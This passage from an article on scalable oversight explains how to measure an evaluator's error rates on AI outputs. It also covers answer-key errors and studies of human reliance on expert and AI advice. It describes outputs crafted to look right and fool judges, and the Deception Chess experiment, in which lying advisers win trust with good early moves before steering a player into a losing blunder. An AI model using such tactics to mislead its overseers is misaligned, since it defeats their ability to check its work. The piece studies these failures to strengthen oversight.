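| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants beat both baselines but stayed about 15 points below the experts. They also became overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose less. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, its answers were right only 81% of the time.

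Later work uses less clearly defined tasks. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who can't fully specify the software they want or reliably check what the model builds. An expert who took no part in producing the result then scores how closely it matches what the user intended.

### Running the test

The transit evaluator could run its own version like this:

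1. Collect outputs with known answers from the same kind of task. Ridership forecasts for lines that opened after the system's training data ended would be suitable, because the system can't have memorised the results.
2. Include wrong outputs that look right. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images, and found that a plausible explanation could win acceptance for a wrong answer. Telling the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of such answers by 25% on average. It helped one judge a great deal and made another slightly worse, so an evaluator has to test the remedy too.
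3. Measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately, as shares of the wrong and right outputs.
4. Compare the result with the evaluator's unaided verdicts and with simply accepting whatever the system chose. If the aid is a critic, score its own verdicts as well, to check that it meets Elasky and colleagues' condition of judging better than the evaluator.
5. Repeat the test after any change to the system, the critic or the evaluator. Error rates measured before a round of training may not hold after it, and rates measured on people may not hold for model judges, as Carro and colleagues' mixed results suggest.

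### An example with 200 cases

Suppose the evaluator judges 100 right outputs and 100 wrong ones without aids, then judges the same outputs with aids after enough time has passed to forget the first verdicts. Half of the wrong outputs contain ordinary mistakes, and an engineer has edited the other half to look right.

| Outputs | Number | Accepted without aids | Accepted with aids |
|---|---|---|---|
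| Right | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong, ordinary mistakes | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong, made to look right | 50 | 35 | 20 |

With aids, the evaluator accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones, so an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3, in favour of the output being right. Without aids, the ratio is 80/55, or about 1.5. Most of the false acceptances that remain with aids are outputs made to look right. If the real system's mistakes are mostly of that kind, the false acceptance rate to use is 40%, and the ratio with aids falls to 2.25.

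The evaluator chose to make half of the test outputs wrong, so its 80% accuracy on them doesn't predict its accuracy in use. That depends on how many of the system's real outputs are bad:

| Real outputs that are bad | Accepted outputs that are bad | Correct verdicts with aids | Correct verdicts if the evaluator accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 88% | 90% |
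| 50% | 25% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 75% | 72% | 10% |

If fewer than one output in eight is bad, the aided evaluator would make fewer mistakes by accepting everything. But this treats building a bad plan and rejecting a good one as equally harmful. If building a bad plan does ten times as much harm, the evaluator does better than accepting everything once about 1.4% of outputs are bad.

The evaluator can estimate the share of bad outputs from how often it accepts outputs in real use. At the rates above, it would accept 90% of outputs if all were good and 30% if all were bad. If it accepts 78%, about a fifth are probably bad. This works only if the evaluator's error rates on the test also hold for real outputs.

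The measured rates are also uncertain. If an evaluator accepts 30 of 100 wrong outputs, its true false-acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. Even an evaluator that accepts none of the 100 could have a true rate of about 3%, which matters if one bad plan would be a disaster.

### When the test is easier than the real task

A test needs cases with known answers, so it tends to leave out questions nobody can answer, where the evaluator most needs help. Bowman and colleagues list a related limitation of their experiment. The assistant had probably trained on similar multiple-choice questions, since these are common on the web, but oversight will matter most on tasks unlike those in training.

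An evaluator's reliability can vary greatly between question sets. In the simulated cross-examinations described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts were informative on GPQA Diamond but uninformative on the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Testing it only on GPQA Diamond would not have revealed this.

The evaluator can at least sort its test cases by difficulty. If it accepts 10% of wrong outputs on easy cases, 20% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones, it should assume a rate of at least 40% for plan A, and perhaps much more, rather than the 23% average.

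The value judgments in the decision have no known correct answers to test against, even in easy cases. Transport experts can say how many people a line carried, but not whether it was worth demolishing a street to build it.

### When the answer key is wrong

As systems improve, a growing share of their apparent mistakes may turn out to be errors in the answer key. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, with solutions supplied by specialists. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web. The researchers had initially marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case.

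The same problem occurs in physics benchmarks. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six of them. Of the 308 errors classified, 194 came from flawed questions or reference answers, 95 from graders that failed to recognise a right answer, and only 19 from genuine mistakes by the audited model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

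The key isn't always wrong when a strong system disagrees with it. Without web search, Astra failed three more of Chandra and colleagues' problems, two of which it wrongly dismissed as impossible to solve. Even repeated disagreement doesn't prove the key wrong, because the system may make the same mistake each time. In all four attempts at one question in the other audit, GPT-5.6 Sol found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead of the numbers themselves.

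When a system disagrees with an answer key, the chance that the system is right depends on both error rates. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, the system is wrong 2% of the time, and their errors are independent and never identical. The system is then right in about 71% of disagreements. If the system is instead wrong 20% of the time, it is right in only 17% of them. A disagreement with the more accurate system is a good reason to re-check the key, but adopting the system's answer without re-checking would replace a correct answer with a wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

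Ideally, whoever re-checks a case should solve it again without knowing which answer came from the system. They should also re-check a random sample of cases where the system and the key agree. For four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions where every GPT-5.6 Sol attempt had been marked wrong. This saves experts' time, but they can't find wrong answers that match a wrong key this way. Such matches may become more common, since some specialists who wrote problems for *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools to help solve them.

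Errors in the key also distort the evaluator's score. In the 200-case example, suppose ten of the outputs marked wrong were really right, and the evaluator accepted nine of them. Its true false acceptance rate would be 21 out of 90, or 23%, instead of 30%. If instead ten of the outputs marked right were really wrong, and the evaluator accepted nine of them, the true rate would be 39 out of 110, or 35%.

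### How people use better advice

An evaluator may not make good use of even an excellent adviser. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) tested this on 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon. The players looked at positions from past games and chose one of four evaluations, from a large advantage for Black to a large advantage for White. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. A correct answer could win them $10.

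One adviser, an International Master stronger than any of the players, got 75% of the positions right. With this adviser's help, the stronger half of the players improved from 41.2% to 50.8% and the weaker half from 32.9% to 42.5%, a gain of 9.6 percentage points for each. If the players had simply followed the advice whenever the adviser was more likely to be right than they were, the stronger half would have gained another 22 points and the weaker half another 30.

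When a player from the weaker half disagreed with the master, the odds were about six to one that the master's answer was better, if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. Yet even when these players knew the master's rating, they kept their own answer 47% of the time. They did not know that the master was right 75% of the time, which they could have learned from a test like the one above.

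Some players knew only that their advice was equally likely to come from the master or from a casual player who got 15% right. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad. The results may not carry over to advice from AI, since chess players have long treated computer analysis as the gold standard. Committing to an answer first may also have made the players reluctant to change it.

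People who see an AI system's suggestions before answering can have the opposite problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from more than 420 people on questions that ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deception. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time on their own and 38.3% of the time when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations.

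That aid looks less successful when compared with the model alone, which scored 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the second gain is small enough to be chance. Across all 952 test questions, always accepting the model's answer scored 68.9%, and the best way of combining it with human judgment scored 69.3%. Xu and colleagues found that the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and that the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

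None of these advisers was trying to mislead anyone. Members of the online forum LessWrong tried a harder version, called Deception Chess, to model someone taking advice from AI systems that might be lying. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a computer opponent. One adviser was honest and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know which was which. All four discussed the moves in a group chat. The organiser managed to run only two games.

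The player won the first game, helped by some simple mistakes from the computer. But the player had not worked out whom to trust, and afterwards gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser. The liars had recommended mostly good moves in the first half of the game to gain trust. The honest adviser had made some bad suggestions, and one liar had correctly argued against one of them.

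The second player was a beginner with stronger advisers, and lost. At the critical moment, one of the liars suggested capturing a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but the player was running out of time, took the rook, and lost a queen as a result. The advisers could discuss only general principles with a beginner, and the honest one struggled to show why his principles were the ones that applied.

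One win in two games is compatible with almost any success rate from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the player's experience, the advisers' strength and the opponent, so they can't show that a wider skill gap caused the loss. After the first game, one suggestion was to test single moves where strong players agree but weak players can't tell who is right. This would be much quicker than playing whole games, making it practical to collect 200 cases and measure how often the player accepts a bad move. It would also stop the player from identifying the liars by seeing how their earlier advice turned out.
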